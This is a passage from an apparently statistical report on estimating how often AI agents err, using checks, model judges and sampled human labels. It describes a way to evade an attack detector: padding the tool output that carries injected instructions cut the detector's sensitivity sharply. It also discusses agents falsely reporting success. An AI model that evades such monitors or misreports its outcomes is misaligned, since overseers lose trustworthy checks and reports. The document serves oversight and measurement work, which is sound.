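Weights become useful when steps have different chances of being selected for review. A team might review 5% of the passed steps that scored just below the threshold, where it expects most misses, and 0.5% of the other passed steps. An error in the first group then counts as 20 and an error in the second as 200. The log should record these probabilities at the time of selection, because the weights depend on them and reconstructing them months later is often impossible. Weights can't correct for a group that had no chance of selection.

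*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to language models' answers. It divides the answers into bands by the model's stated confidence, simulates labelling a random sample from each band, and weights the results by band size. The stated confidence was often badly wrong as a probability, but the estimates of GPT-5.5's accuracy on a benchmark had almost no bias over 5,000 simulated audits at each of several label budgets. This is because the confidence only determines the bands, and the answers to label are chosen at random within each band. A check's raw score can be used to form bands in the same way, even if a score of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of error.

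Choi and colleagues also calculate the range of base rates that the labels would allow without random selection. In the worked example, the reviewer found 25 errors in 1,300 steps, and the other 198,700 steps could all be correct or all be wrong. From the labels alone, the base rate could be anywhere from 0.01% to 99.4%. The much narrower range in the worked example depends entirely on having drawn the steps at random.

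### Resampling whole runs

The intervals so far treat steps as independent, which they usually aren't. Suppose the 200,000 steps come from 1,000 runs of 200 steps, and all 6,000 flags fall in 60 runs, 100 in each, because those runs involve a supplier with odd invoice numbers.

The flag rate in the log is exactly 3%. But a team usually wants to know how often the check will flag steps next month, which depends partly on which runs happen to occur. If steps were independent, the 95% interval for the underlying flag rate would be 2.93% to 3.07%. Treating runs as the independent units gives about 2.3% to 3.7%, ten times as wide. The false-reject rate could then be from about 2.1% to 3.5%.

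The labels are also clustered, because the 300 labelled flags come from 60 runs, about five per run. If labels within a run have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is about 300 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 100, and the interval for precision widens from 5–12% to about 4–15%.

A bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the false-reject rate without a separate formula for each quantity. The analyst draws 1,000 runs from the log at random with replacement, so some runs appear more than once and others not at all. Each run keeps all of its steps, flags and weighted labels. The analyst computes the false-reject rate from these runs, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) also recommends resampling whichever unit matches the design of the evaluation.

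The bootstrap works poorly for sensitivity when there is only one known miss. About 37% of the resampled sets leave out the run that contains it, which gives a sensitivity estimate of 100%. If only the misses varied, the lower end of the interval would be around 45%, compared with 31% in the worked example. With no known misses, every resampled set would give 100%, and the interval would have no width. An exact binomial interval is safer for a count this small. It assumes that steps are independent, which is a fair approximation here because 1,000 random draws from 1,000 runs average one per run.

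### Estimating the base rate from the flag rate

Labelling is slow, while a new flag rate is available every day. It would be convenient to measure S and F once and then follow the base rate from the flag rate alone. The flag rate consists of caught errors and false alarms:

r = πS + (1 − π)F

Solving for π gives

π = (r − F) / (S − F)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978 to correct disease rates from imperfect screening tests. The numerator is the observed flag rate minus the flag rate expected if every step were correct. The denominator is the check's flag rate on wrong steps minus its flag rate on correct steps.

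The estimator works well when the flag rate is far above the false-reject rate. The table below assumes 71% sensitivity and gives the estimated base rate for three values of F that a team could easily confuse.

| Flag rate | If F is 2.6% | If F is 2.8% | If F is 3.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.8% | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| 3.5% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 3% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0% |
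| 2.5% | −0.1% | −0.4% | −0.7% |

Uncertainty in F hardly matters at a flag rate of 10%, but at 3% it can change the estimate from zero to 1,200 errors in 200,000 steps. An error of 0.1 percentage points in F shifts the estimate by about 0.15 points in every row, which is trivial if 10% of steps are wrong but half of the total if 0.3% are. With F held fixed, the estimator also counts a rise in false alarms as a rise in errors. If an unusual batch of correct invoices raises F from 2.8% to 3.5% and the team keeps using 2.8%, it will conclude that its agent has become several times worse.

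*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example that shows how easily this happens with real data. In a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests (5.3%) were positive. In a separate study, the test detected 208 of 221 infections and gave one false positive among 32 uninfected people, so F was 3.1%. The corrected infection rate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the separate study. The corrected rate would have been 5.7% if none of them had tested positive, and about −1% if two had.

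A negative estimate means that no base rate would be expected to produce the observed flag rate with the assumed S and F. This could be due to chance, or the error rates may come from cases unlike the current ones. Analysts often replace negative values with zero, which hides the problem. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, on human review of alarms from industrial machinery, also sets such estimates to zero, but it corrects each group of alarms separately and uses a range for the reviewers' false-positive rate. For the group with the most hard cases, the range is 15% to 30%. If reviewers with 90% sensitivity called 25% of that group real faults, the true share could be between zero and 13%.

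When a check flags nothing, as happened with the coffee-ordering agent's gate, the numerator is zero or negative and the formula can't recover the true rate.

### The estimator's revival for model judges

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply the Rogan-Gladen estimator to language models that grade other models' answers. They argue that publishing a judge's raw scores is a mistake, and they provide a corrected estimate with an interval that accounts for the limited number of human labels. They treat an accepted answer as the positive result, so their "sensitivity" is the specificity of a check that flags errors.

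In the main simulation, the judge flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. It grades 1,000 answers, and humans label another 200 to measure its error rates. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 accuracy levels, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never did, except at a few levels where the judge's two kinds of mistake roughly cancelled out.

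Lee and colleagues also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and labels for 10% of the pairs. The intervals for six models' win rates were 18 to 27 percentage points wide and contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials. That is a decent result for a win rate, but an interval with correct coverage can still be too wide to be useful for rare errors. With the simulated judge and an error rate of 1%, their variance formula gives a margin of about plus or minus ten percentage points.

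*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the estimator with several alternatives. One of them, prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's average verdict on all cases and subtracts its average error on the labelled ones. The most efficient estimators in the comparison replace each verdict with the share of labelled cases with that verdict that were really positive. For a check, this means adding rP and (1 − r)M, as the worked example did to get a base rate of 0.34%.

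Chen and colleagues proved that, in large samples, Rogan-Gladen has higher variance than these methods whenever the judge is imperfect. In a test on real votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with 10% of the votes used as labels, 90% intervals for the win rate averaged 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan-Gladen and 27 to 30 with the best alternatives. However, the judges in this test were poor, with S − F between 0.14 and 0.46. The formula divides by S − F, so small values widen the interval.

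The two studies make different recommendations because they make different assumptions about the labels. Chen and colleagues draw them at random from the data they want to describe, while Lee and colleagues allow the labelled set to have a different base rate from that data. When Lee and colleagues fixed the true accuracy at 50% and varied the accuracy in the labelled set from 25% to 75%, Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased and the alternatives were biased. Rogan-Gladen has this advantage only if S and F stay the same when the base rate changes. So a team with fresh random labels from its own log should use the weighted counts, and fall back on Rogan-Gladen for periods without new labels.

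Using a judge to save human labels is also difficult. Choi and colleagues had each of eight models grade the answers of the other seven on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Calibrating the judge would take fewer human labels than checking a random sample of answers in only 6 of the 56 pairings, and that count excludes the effort of finding enough wrong answers to calibrate on. Claude Sonnet 5 graded 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it as the judge would take four times as many human labels as checking answers directly.

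Fiedler examines what happens when researchers measure a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuse them for another's. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro's biology questions, where Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With shared error rates, the Rogan-Gladen estimate put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with another, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. When he measured the error rates separately for each model, the results no longer put Gemma significantly behind, but the first judge's interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

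A company would repeat this mistake if it upgraded its agent's model and used the old S and F to decide whether the new agent makes fewer errors. Fiedler recommends reporting S − F, known as Youden's J, for each model, because mistakes in the assumed error rates affect the estimate in proportion to 1/J. This is good advice, but a high J isn't enough when errors are rare. The check in the worked example has a J of 0.68, about the same as the best value in Fiedler's case study, yet the Rogan-Gladen estimate is useless at a flag rate of 3%. A more direct test is to check whether the flag rate lies inside the interval for the false-reject rate. If it does, the flags are compatible with an agent that makes no errors.

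## How many labels are needed and what they cost

At a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample contains about one wrong step per thousand, so finding 100 errors takes about 100,000 labels. At five minutes per label, the work takes about 8,300 hours, or more than four years for one full-time reviewer. If reviewers cost $60 an hour, the labels cost about $500,000.

A team would want 100 errors in its sample because an estimate of sensitivity depends only on the steps that are wrong, not on the other 99,900. If a check flags 85 of the 100 errors, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 76% to 91%. If the sample has only 20 errors and the check flags 17, the interval runs from about 62% to 97%.

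### The rule of three

Smaller samples can still rule out high rates. Suppose a check flags none of n correct steps. If its false-reject rate were F, the chance of this would be (1 − F)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once F exceeds about 3/n. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

| False-reject rate to rule out | Correct steps needed, with no flags | Hours at five minutes per label |
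|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 5 |
| 1% | 299 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 |

A single flag weakens the result. If the check flags one of the 299 steps, the upper limit rises from 1% to 1.6%.

A company that already runs the check on its agent can avoid most of these hours, because the flag rate in its log is an upper limit on the false-reject rate. No such shortcut exists for missed errors. The earlier log had 194,000 passed steps and about 480 caught errors. To show that sensitivity is at least 90%, the team would have to establish that the check missed at most 53 errors, or 0.027% of the passed steps. They would need to label about 10,900 passed steps, which takes some 900 hours, and find no errors. Even if the true sensitivity were 95%, a sample that large would contain no errors only about a quarter of the time.

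The rule also assumes that reviewers spot every error. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, adjust it for reviewers who don't. Ruling out a 5% rate takes 59 clean transcripts if the reviewer catches everything, but 119 if the reviewer catches half. (Their figures for a 2.5% rate, 99 and 199, are really the ones for 3%. The correct figures are 119 and 239.)

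### Choosing which steps to label

Labels go further if the team divides the log into groups, or strata, by verdict and raw score, and samples some more heavily than others. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives the split that minimises the variance of the estimated total number of errors. Each group gets labels in proportion to

N × √(p(1 − p))

where N is the number of steps in the group and p is the share that are wrong. A group needs many labels if it is large or if its steps vary a lot in whether they are wrong.

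Suppose the team splits the passed steps in the earlier log by score, and guesses the error rates below. It can afford 1,300 labels.

| Group | Steps | Assumed error rate | N × √(p(1 − p)) | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6,000 | 8% | 1,628 | 346 |
| Passed, score just below threshold | 4,000 | 3% | 682 | 145 |
| Passed, lower score | 190,000 | 0.04% | 3,799 | 809 |

Under these assumptions, the log contains 676 errors. With 1,300 labels drawn at random from the whole log, the standard error of the estimated total would be about 322. Neyman allocation reduces it to about 169 with the same number of labels. Random sampling would need about 4,700 labels to match that.

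The best way to split the labels depends on what the team wants to estimate. For sensitivity, the best split is about 170 flagged steps, 170 steps just below the threshold and 960 lower-scoring steps, because the number of missed errors is the most uncertain part of the estimate. For the false-reject rate, nearly all the labels should go to flagged steps.

Neyman allocation has two weaknesses when errors are rare. First, it requires error rates that nobody knows yet, so teams usually estimate them from a small pilot sample. The pilot will probably contain no errors from the lowest-scoring group, and the formula would then assign that group no labels, although it contains 76 errors. Setting a minimum number of labels for every group prevents this. Second, even a sample of 809 labels from that group will contain no errors about 72% of the time. If it contains one, the estimate jumps by 235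 errors.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gives each item its own probability of selection, based on its score, instead of sorting items into groups. Pinterest uses it to estimate the share of views that go to content violating its policies, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. A small constant added to the score keeps every item's chance above zero. Weighting each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection then removes the bias from the estimate. In production, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone.

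Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violating, and drew 10,000 at a time. Using the score to choose the sample narrowed the interval by about 46%, as much as having more than three times as many labels would. Squaring the score narrowed it by about another 15%. But raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, even though 20% of the sample was violating.

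This happens because the weights are so uneven. When scores are raised to the fourth power, an item with a score of 0.9 is 6,561 times as likely to enter the sample as an equally popular item with a score of 0.1. A low-scoring violation that enters the sample therefore counts 6,561 times as much as the high-scoring one. As a result, the 10,000 labels were worth only about 100 equally weighted ones.

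A poor score is less harmful. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated scores much less informative, the interval widened by 63%, but the estimates stayed unbiased.

### A study that still ran short of errors

Mohl and colleagues built scanners, language models that read transcripts of agents on benchmarks and look for four kinds of flaw in the benchmark, such as an answer in a file that the agent can open. They wanted about 100 confirmed cases to estimate a scanner's sensitivity. At a 10% violation rate, random sampling would have required about 1,000 transcripts, so they aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark. They weighted each result by the inverse of its transcript's probability of being selected.

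Reviewers produced 742 labels across the four flaws, but no flaw came near 100 confirmed cases. These are the results for the scanner that used GPT-5.4:

| Flaw in the benchmark | Confirmed cases | Share flagged, unweighted | Sensitivity, weighted | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can see the answer | 62 | 84% | 70% | 58–84% |
| Unclear answer format | 20 | 70% | 25% | 13–51% |
| Answer is easy to guess | 19 | 95% | 93% | 80–100% |
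| Broken tools | 10 | 90% | 74% | 42–100% |

The scanner flagged 14 of the 20 transcripts with an unclear answer format, but its estimated sensitivity is only 25% because each of the six misses came from the large unflagged group and so represents many more transcripts than a flagged case does. In each of the last two rows, the scanner missed only one confirmed case. That is too few for the bootstrap to work well, so the upper limit of 100% is not very informative.

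The reviewers could also see the scanner's output when they labelled these transcripts. If it influenced them, the true sensitivities are probably lower than those in the table.

Planting errors is a cheaper way to get positive cases, and Mohl and colleagues did this while developing the scanners. But when they gave agents access to the correct answer, the agents often ignored it and did the task honestly, sometimes failing, so those transcripts contained no violation. The researchers left planted cases out of their results. This was sensible because planted cases may be easier or harder to detect than natural ones.

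### False alarms in the labels

The base-rate problem also applies to reviewers, since they are a kind of check too. Suppose they label 100,000 steps, of which 100 are wrong. They find 90% of the errors (90 steps) but also mark 0.5% of the correct steps (about 500) as wrong. The measured base rate is then 0.6%, about six times the true rate, and only 15% of the steps they marked as wrong actually are.

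Mistakes like these can badly distort an estimate of sensitivity. Suppose the check actually catches 90% of errors and has a false-reject rate of 3%. If its false alarms are unrelated to the reviewers' mistakes, it flags 81 of the 90 real errors and 15 of the 500 correct steps that reviewers labeled as errors. Its apparent sensitivity is then 96 / 590, or 16%. If instead the same odd-looking steps mislead the reviewers and trigger the check, it could flag all 500, and its apparent sensitivity would be 98%. The estimated false-reject rate changes much less, from 3.0% to 2.5%.

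Dobi and colleagues derive the bias in the measured rate. If s is the share of real errors that the labeller finds and f is the share of correct items that the labeller marks as wrong, the measured rate follows the earlier formula for the flag rate, with s and f in place of S and F. Its relative error is approximately f/π − (1 − s), where π is the true rate. Missed errors can lower the measured rate by at most 100%, but false marks can inflate it without limit as π gets smaller. With the reviewers above, the measured rate is too high when the true rate is below about 4.8% and too low above that.

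Pinterest labels mostly with language models, checks them against human labels, and normally publishes the uncorrected rate. It applies the Rogan-Gladen correction when f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between model and human labels approaches the smallest change the metric is meant to detect. This rule is reasonable but hard to follow when errors are very rare. At a measured rate of 0.1%, f would have to be below 0.01%. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 30,000 correct items with no false marks, or 2,500 hours of trusted review at five minutes each.

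The assumed 0.5% may be too low. In one of Pinterest's policy areas, GPT-5.4's false-positive rate, measured against expert labels, was 2.7 percentage points below that of a single trained human reviewer, so the reviewer's rate was at least 2.7%. The test items may have been harder to judge than ordinary content, but ledger entries and shell commands can be hard to judge too.

### Reviewing the positives again

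A second review of every step marked as wrong takes little time because few steps are marked. In the example, it covers 590 steps and takes about 49 hours, compared with 8,300 hours for the first review. If the second reviewer confirms 95% of the real errors and clears 95% of the false ones, about 86 real and 25 false errors remain. The measured error rate drops from 0.6% to 0.11%.

This works much less well if both reviewers find the same steps confusing. If the second reviewer clears only half of the false errors, the measured rate is still 0.34%. Dobi and colleagues report that mistaken positives are rarely harmless content and typically borderline cases, which a second reviewer is most likely to get wrong as well. They have experts do this review and use the disputed cases to revise the labelling instructions.

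A second review of positives also can't find the ten errors that the first reviewers missed. Sending the second reviewer 1,000 of the steps marked correct would probably not reveal any of them. The measured rate of 0.11% is close to the true rate partly because the missed errors offset most of the false positives that remain, which won't happen in general.

Choosing when to do a second review can bias the measured rate. When the rate rises unexpectedly, Pinterest has experts check the positive labels that most affect it before accepting the rise. This makes sense because wrong labels push the rate up when violations are rare. However, a team that double-checks only increases will overturn more false rises than false falls.

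### Combining cheap labels with trusted ones

Language models can label far more steps than people can. Pinterest puts the cost of 1,000 model labels about 95% below that of human review. Several methods therefore use a model to label everything and people to measure the model's mistakes.

One option is to apply the Rogan-Gladen formula to the model's verdicts. Lee and colleagues developed an adaptive way to divide the human labels between wrong and correct cases. It begins with a pilot, for example ten cases of each kind, to get rough error rates for the judge. The rest of the budget then follows a formula that approximately minimises the width of the final interval. In terms of a check that flags errors, the formula is

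wrong cases / correct cases = r / (1 − r) × √((1 − S) / F)

where r is the flag rate. In simulations with 200 human labels, this gave narrower intervals than an equal split.

The formula assumes that the judge is nearly perfect, so that its flag rate is close to the true error rate. This assumption fails when most flags are false alarms. For the earlier log, with r = 3%, S = 71% and F = 2.8%, the formula gives one wrong step for every ten correct ones, while minimising the underlying variance directly gives about one for every 107. Either way, most of the labels should go to correct steps, because uncertainty about the false-reject rate dominates. A team estimating only the base rate this way therefore doesn't need to search for errors.

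The judge may not be needed. Lee and colleagues compare their method with using the same number of human labels on a simple random sample. If the judge is equally accurate on wrong and correct cases, their condition implies that it helps only if it misjudges fewer than about 15% of each kind at a base rate of 50%, about 1% at a base rate of 1%, and about 0.1% at a base rate of 0.1%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. For the earlier log, the Rogan-Gladen estimate would need about 18 times as many human labels as labelling steps at random.

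Prediction-powered inference instead subtracts the model's average error on the trusted sample from the average of its labels over all steps. Suppose a model marks 3.0% of 200,000 steps as wrong. In a random sample of 1,000 steps, it marks 31 as wrong, while trusted reviewers mark only 4. The model overstates the rate by 2.7 percentage points in the sample, so the estimate is 3.0% − 2.7% = 0.3%. The trusted sample must be representative of the full log, or the correction will be wrong.

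The model helps only if its labels predict the trusted ones well. On the earlier log, the basic method's estimate has about eight times the variance of one that ignores the model, because the model disagrees with reviewers far more often than real errors occur. A later version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the model's labels less weight when they aren't informative. With the best weight and unlimited model labels, a model with 71% sensitivity and a 2.8% false-reject rate reduces the number of trusted labels needed by half when 50% of steps are wrong, but by only about 5% when 0.34% are wrong.

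In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept some bias in exchange for lower variance. They estimate the judge's error rates and the failure rate together, restricting the error rates to ranges calculated from the human labels. This reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that don't divide the cases into groups. Dividing cases by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when there were few human labels, but a 30% improvement would do little to make up for a shortage of 100,000 labels.

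### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, use the judge's numerical score instead of its yes-or-no verdict. They fit a curve that converts each score into an expected trusted label, apply it to all the responses, and correct for its average error on the responses that have trusted labels. Their main test covers 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five model configurations. GPT-4.1-nano supplied the scores, and GPT-5 supplied the trusted labels at about 16 times the cost.

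With trusted labels for 5% of the prompts, the method ranked 99% of pairs of configurations correctly. It cost about $4, compared with $55 for having GPT-5 label everything. That saving depends on reusing one curve for all five configurations, and the $4 excludes the extra labels needed to check that the curve still fits. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 such labels for each new configuration. The check was useful in their test, where the curve overrated a deliberately unhelpful configuration by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. A company that changes its agent's model would need a similar check.

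A separate test on 9,999 pairs of answers compared the method with Rogan-Gladen using the same number of trusted labels. The method's intervals were about plus or minus 1.5 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for Rogan-Gladen, and both methods' intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. According to the paper, Rogan-Gladen's intervals were wider because turning scores into yes-or-no verdicts loses information and because the judge was weak at separating the two classes. But about half of the cases were positive, so the test doesn't show that the advantage would be as large for rare errors.

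The ranking reversed when the share of positive cases in the calibration data differed from that in the test data, which was about 51%. The new method's estimate was 14 percentage points too low when 30% of the calibration cases were positive, and 14 points too high when 70% were. Rogan-Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 points.

An audit sample with extra flagged steps has this kind of mismatch by design, but the team can correct it using the logged selection probabilities. An old set of labelled incidents usually lacks these probabilities, so the team can't make the same correction.

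## When base rates differ by task and change over time

Most agents do several kinds of work, and some kinds go wrong far more often than others. Suppose an office agent takes 100,000 steps a month. Lookups, such as finding a customer's address, make up 80% of the steps, and 0.2% of lookups are wrong. Form filling makes up 15% of the steps, with an error rate of 2%, and edits across several files make up 5%, with an error rate of 10%. A check runs on every step at operating point B, with 80% sensitivity and a 2% false-reject rate.

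| Task type | Steps | Wrong steps | Caught errors | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups | 80,000 | 160 | 128 | 1,597 | 7% |
| Form filling | 15,000 | 300 | 240 | 294 | 45% |
| Multi-file edits | 5,000 | 500 | 400 | 90 | 82% |
| All steps | 100,000 | 960 | 768 | 1,981 | 28% |

The pooled precision of 28% doesn't describe any of the three task types. A reviewer who learns that most flags are false will be right about flagged lookups but wrong about flagged edits. Lookups produce 81% of the false alarms but only 17% of the caught errors.

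Pooled precision also depends on the mix of tasks. If the company doubles the number of lookups it gives the agent, pooled precision falls from 28% to 20%, even though the agent and the check perform the same as before on each task.

As with the ledger, a better agent lowers the precision of an unchanged check. If a new model halves the error rate on every task, precision falls to 4% for lookups, 29% for form filling and 68% for edits, and overall precision falls from 28% to 16%. A manager could easily conclude from this drop that the check has broken.

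### How much base rates vary in practice

Advani's data on false successes show how much the base rate can vary between settings. False successes make up between 3% and 76% of failures, depending on the setting. But a check also has to judge the runs that succeeded, so its base rate is the share of all runs:

| Setting | All runs | Failed runs | False successes | Share of failed runs | Share of all runs |
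|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | 1,797 | 393 | about 177 | 45% | 10% |
| τ²-bench, retail | 4,029 | 895 | about 424 | 47% | 11% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 15 | 3% | 0.4% |
| AppWorld, two agent designs | 3,510 | 1,879 with a stated outcome | 1,425 | 76% | 41% |

The 76% for AppWorld is a share of the failed runs in which the agent stated an outcome, and it covers only the two agent designs that sometimes admit failure. Advani left out all other AppWorld failures.

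If the word-count classifier's error rates at the 10% review budget held in every domain, its precision would be about 60% on airline tasks and 5% on telecom tasks. Advani suggests that telecom has so few false successes because the simulated customer can check the result independently, but he treats this as a hypothesis because he had only one such domain and 15 cases.

The share of failures that are false successes also varies by model and task difficulty. On τ²-bench, it was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. On AppWorld, it was 88% for the easiest tasks and 70% for the hardest. Agents presumably fail easy tasks less often, so easy tasks don't necessarily produce more false successes per run.

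### When only the base rate moves

A change in the base rate alone is relatively easy to correct for. Suppose a classifier gives each step a probability of being wrong, and those probabilities were accurate when the base rate was π. If the base rate is now π′, Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

The usual reference for this correction in machine learning is Saerens and colleagues (2002). The correction also works for differences between tasks. Suppose the office agent's classifier doesn't use the task type, and its probabilities are accurate for the pooled base rate of 0.96%. If it gives a step a 30% probability of being wrong, the corrected probability is about 8% for a lookup, 47% for filling in a form, and 83% for an edit. If the classifier already uses the task type, the correction would count the difference between tasks twice.

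The new base rate is often unknown. One way to estimate it is to start with a guess, correct every score using that guess, take the average corrected probability as the next guess, and repeat until the estimate stops changing. This method relies on the classifier's original probabilities being accurate, and many classifiers produce inaccurate ones.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, avoid that requirement. They imagine a pneumonia classifier that flags about 0.1% of patients in late summer and 5% in January. They call a change "label shift" when a disease becomes more or less common but sick and healthy patients each look the same as before. For an agent, the share of wrong steps changes, but wrong and correct steps each look the same as before. The check's sensitivity and false-reject rate then stay fixed, because its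 output depends only on its input.

For a check that either passes or flags, their estimator reduces to the Rogan-Gladen formula. The general version handles several kinds of error. Suppose a check labels ledger entries as correct, duplicate or wrong amount. The share of entries that it labels as duplicates is

Σ (share of entries truly of kind j) × (how often the check labels kind j as a duplicate)

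where the sum runs over the three kinds. The check's other two labels give similar equations. The team measures how often the check confuses one kind with another on old labelled data, reads the share of each label from the new log, and solves for the true shares.

The method also requires every kind of error in the new data to have occurred in the labelled data, so it fails if an upgraded agent makes a new kind of mistake. The check must also respond differently to each kind of error. If it labels duplicates and wrong amounts in the same proportions, its labels can't show which of the two has become more common.

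Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the truth as the data grow, even when the check is biased or inaccurate. But their error bound is looser when the check separates errors from non-errors poorly, or when either is rare in the labelled data. A team can therefore improve the estimates by including a larger share of errors in the calibration data than occurs naturally. Under label shift, this doesn't bias the check's measured error rates.

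They also show that, under these conditions, the classifier's labels keep the same distribution if and only if the base rates haven't changed. A team can therefore test for a changed base rate by comparing flag rates from two periods, without labelling anything. The test works much better for common errors. If the error rate on multi-file edits doubles from 10% to 20%, the flag rate goes from 9.8% to 17.6%, and about 300 edits from each period give an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. If the error rate on lookups doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%, the flag rate goes from 2.16% to 2.31%, and the same chance of detection takes about 140,000 lookups from each period. A rise in the false-reject rate from 2% to 2.16% would raise the flag rate by the same amount.

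Lipton and colleagues contrast label shift with covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but each input is as likely as before to be wrong. This may happen when an agent starts handling more foreign invoices. If the check flags correct foreign invoices more often than correct domestic ones, its overall false-reject rate rises and the label shift assumption no longer holds. Grouping invoices by country would largely solve this, because the change in the mix wouldn't affect the rates within each group.

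### When the check's own error rates move

New tools can break the label-shift assumption. Abbasi and colleagues tested this by hiding tool names in AgentDrift's test runs, which made those tools unfamiliar to the detectors without changing the agents' behaviour or the share of attacks. With every name hidden, the logistic regression's false-reject rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7%, and the small neural network's rose from 4.5% to 73.7%.

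Correcting for a changed base rate would make things worse here. With the names hidden, the logistic regression would flag about 65% of sessions if 2% were attacked. A team that still assumed the old error rates would then estimate that about 80% of its sessions were attacked. For the neural network, the estimate would be above 100%, so the team would at least know that something was wrong.

The neural network fails because it represents every unfamiliar tool with the same internal code. That code never appeared in its training data, so its response to the code is arbitrary. When the researchers randomly replaced 20% of the tools in the training data with this code, the false-reject rate stayed between about 5% and 7% however many names they hid, and performance on familiar tools didn't suffer. The network still ranked runs less well without the names. Its AUROC fell from 0.943 to 0.794.

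Abbasi and colleagues also trained detectors on four of AgentDrift's five domains and tested them on the fifth. The logistic regression flagged between 50% and 72% of correct runs in the new domain, compared with 12% to 32% when its training data had included that domain. Another detector uses a language model to convert the text of each step into numbers, so it doesn't need a learned code for each tool, but its threshold didn't carry over to new domains either. In three domains, its false-reject rate rose from about 0.1% to between 5% and 11%. In banking and email, its sensitivity fell from 80% on the standard test to 35% and 62%, respectively. A drop in sensitivity is harder to notice than a rise in false rejects because it produces no extra flags.

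They then tried to correct the thresholds without labels, using 200 runs from the new domain to set thresholds that would flag the same share of runs as before. This lowered the logistic regression's false-reject rate to between 22% and 31% on average. But at a 2% attack rate, the neural network's sensitivity would be only 12% to 27%. The method restores the share of runs flagged but can't make the detector better at choosing which runs to flag. It also assumes that the base rate hasn't changed. If attacks became more common, it would raise the threshold and hide the increase.

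These are extreme tests, because AgentDrift's domains have no tools in common. A company that adds two tools to an agent with thirty should expect a smaller effect. But small changes to the input can also matter. Adding 1,200 characters to the tool output that carried the attacker's instructions cut the logistic regression's sensitivity from 77% to 3%. An ordinary software update that made tool outputs longer might have a similar effect.

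Naagarajan and Streif tested a milder change. Their activation monitor uses successful runs as a reference, which can become outdated when the agent changes. They made the airline agent choose its words more randomly and collected 150 new runs, of which 41 succeeded. The monitor's AUROC was 0.818 on the original agent, 0.793 on the changed agent with the old reference, and 0.814 on the changed agent with a new reference.

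That is a small loss, and with only 41 successful runs it could be chance. It is also weak evidence about replacing the agent's model, which would probably alter the activations far more. They didn't report the false-reject rate on the changed agent, so the old threshold may have failed even though the AUROC hardly moved. In a separate test, the AUROC stayed above 0.8 with as few as five successful runs in the reference. But five runs are far too few to set a threshold that flags 10% of successful runs.

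A change in the customers had a larger effect on their text-based monitor. When they replaced the model that played the customer, without changing how the agent chose its words, the text-based monitor's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while the activation monitor's rose from 0.781 to 0.810. A company's text-based check could therefore get worse because the company started serving a different group of customers.

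Advani's classifiers performed better on a new agent model than on a new domain. The average AUROC was about 0.90 when the test runs came from a model absent from the training data, but only 0.69 when a word-count classifier was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised the AUROC to between 0.79 and 0.83. In a domain like telecom, where 0.4% of runs are false successes, finding 50 of them by random sampling would take about 13,500 runs.

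### Telling the two kinds of change apart

Both kinds of change can produce the same precision. This table shows what would happen to the office agent's form filling:

| Change | Flag rate | Precision | False-reject rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6% | 45% | 2% |
| Agent makes half as many errors | 2.8% | 29% | 2% |
| Agent makes twice as many errors | 5.1% | 63% | 2% |
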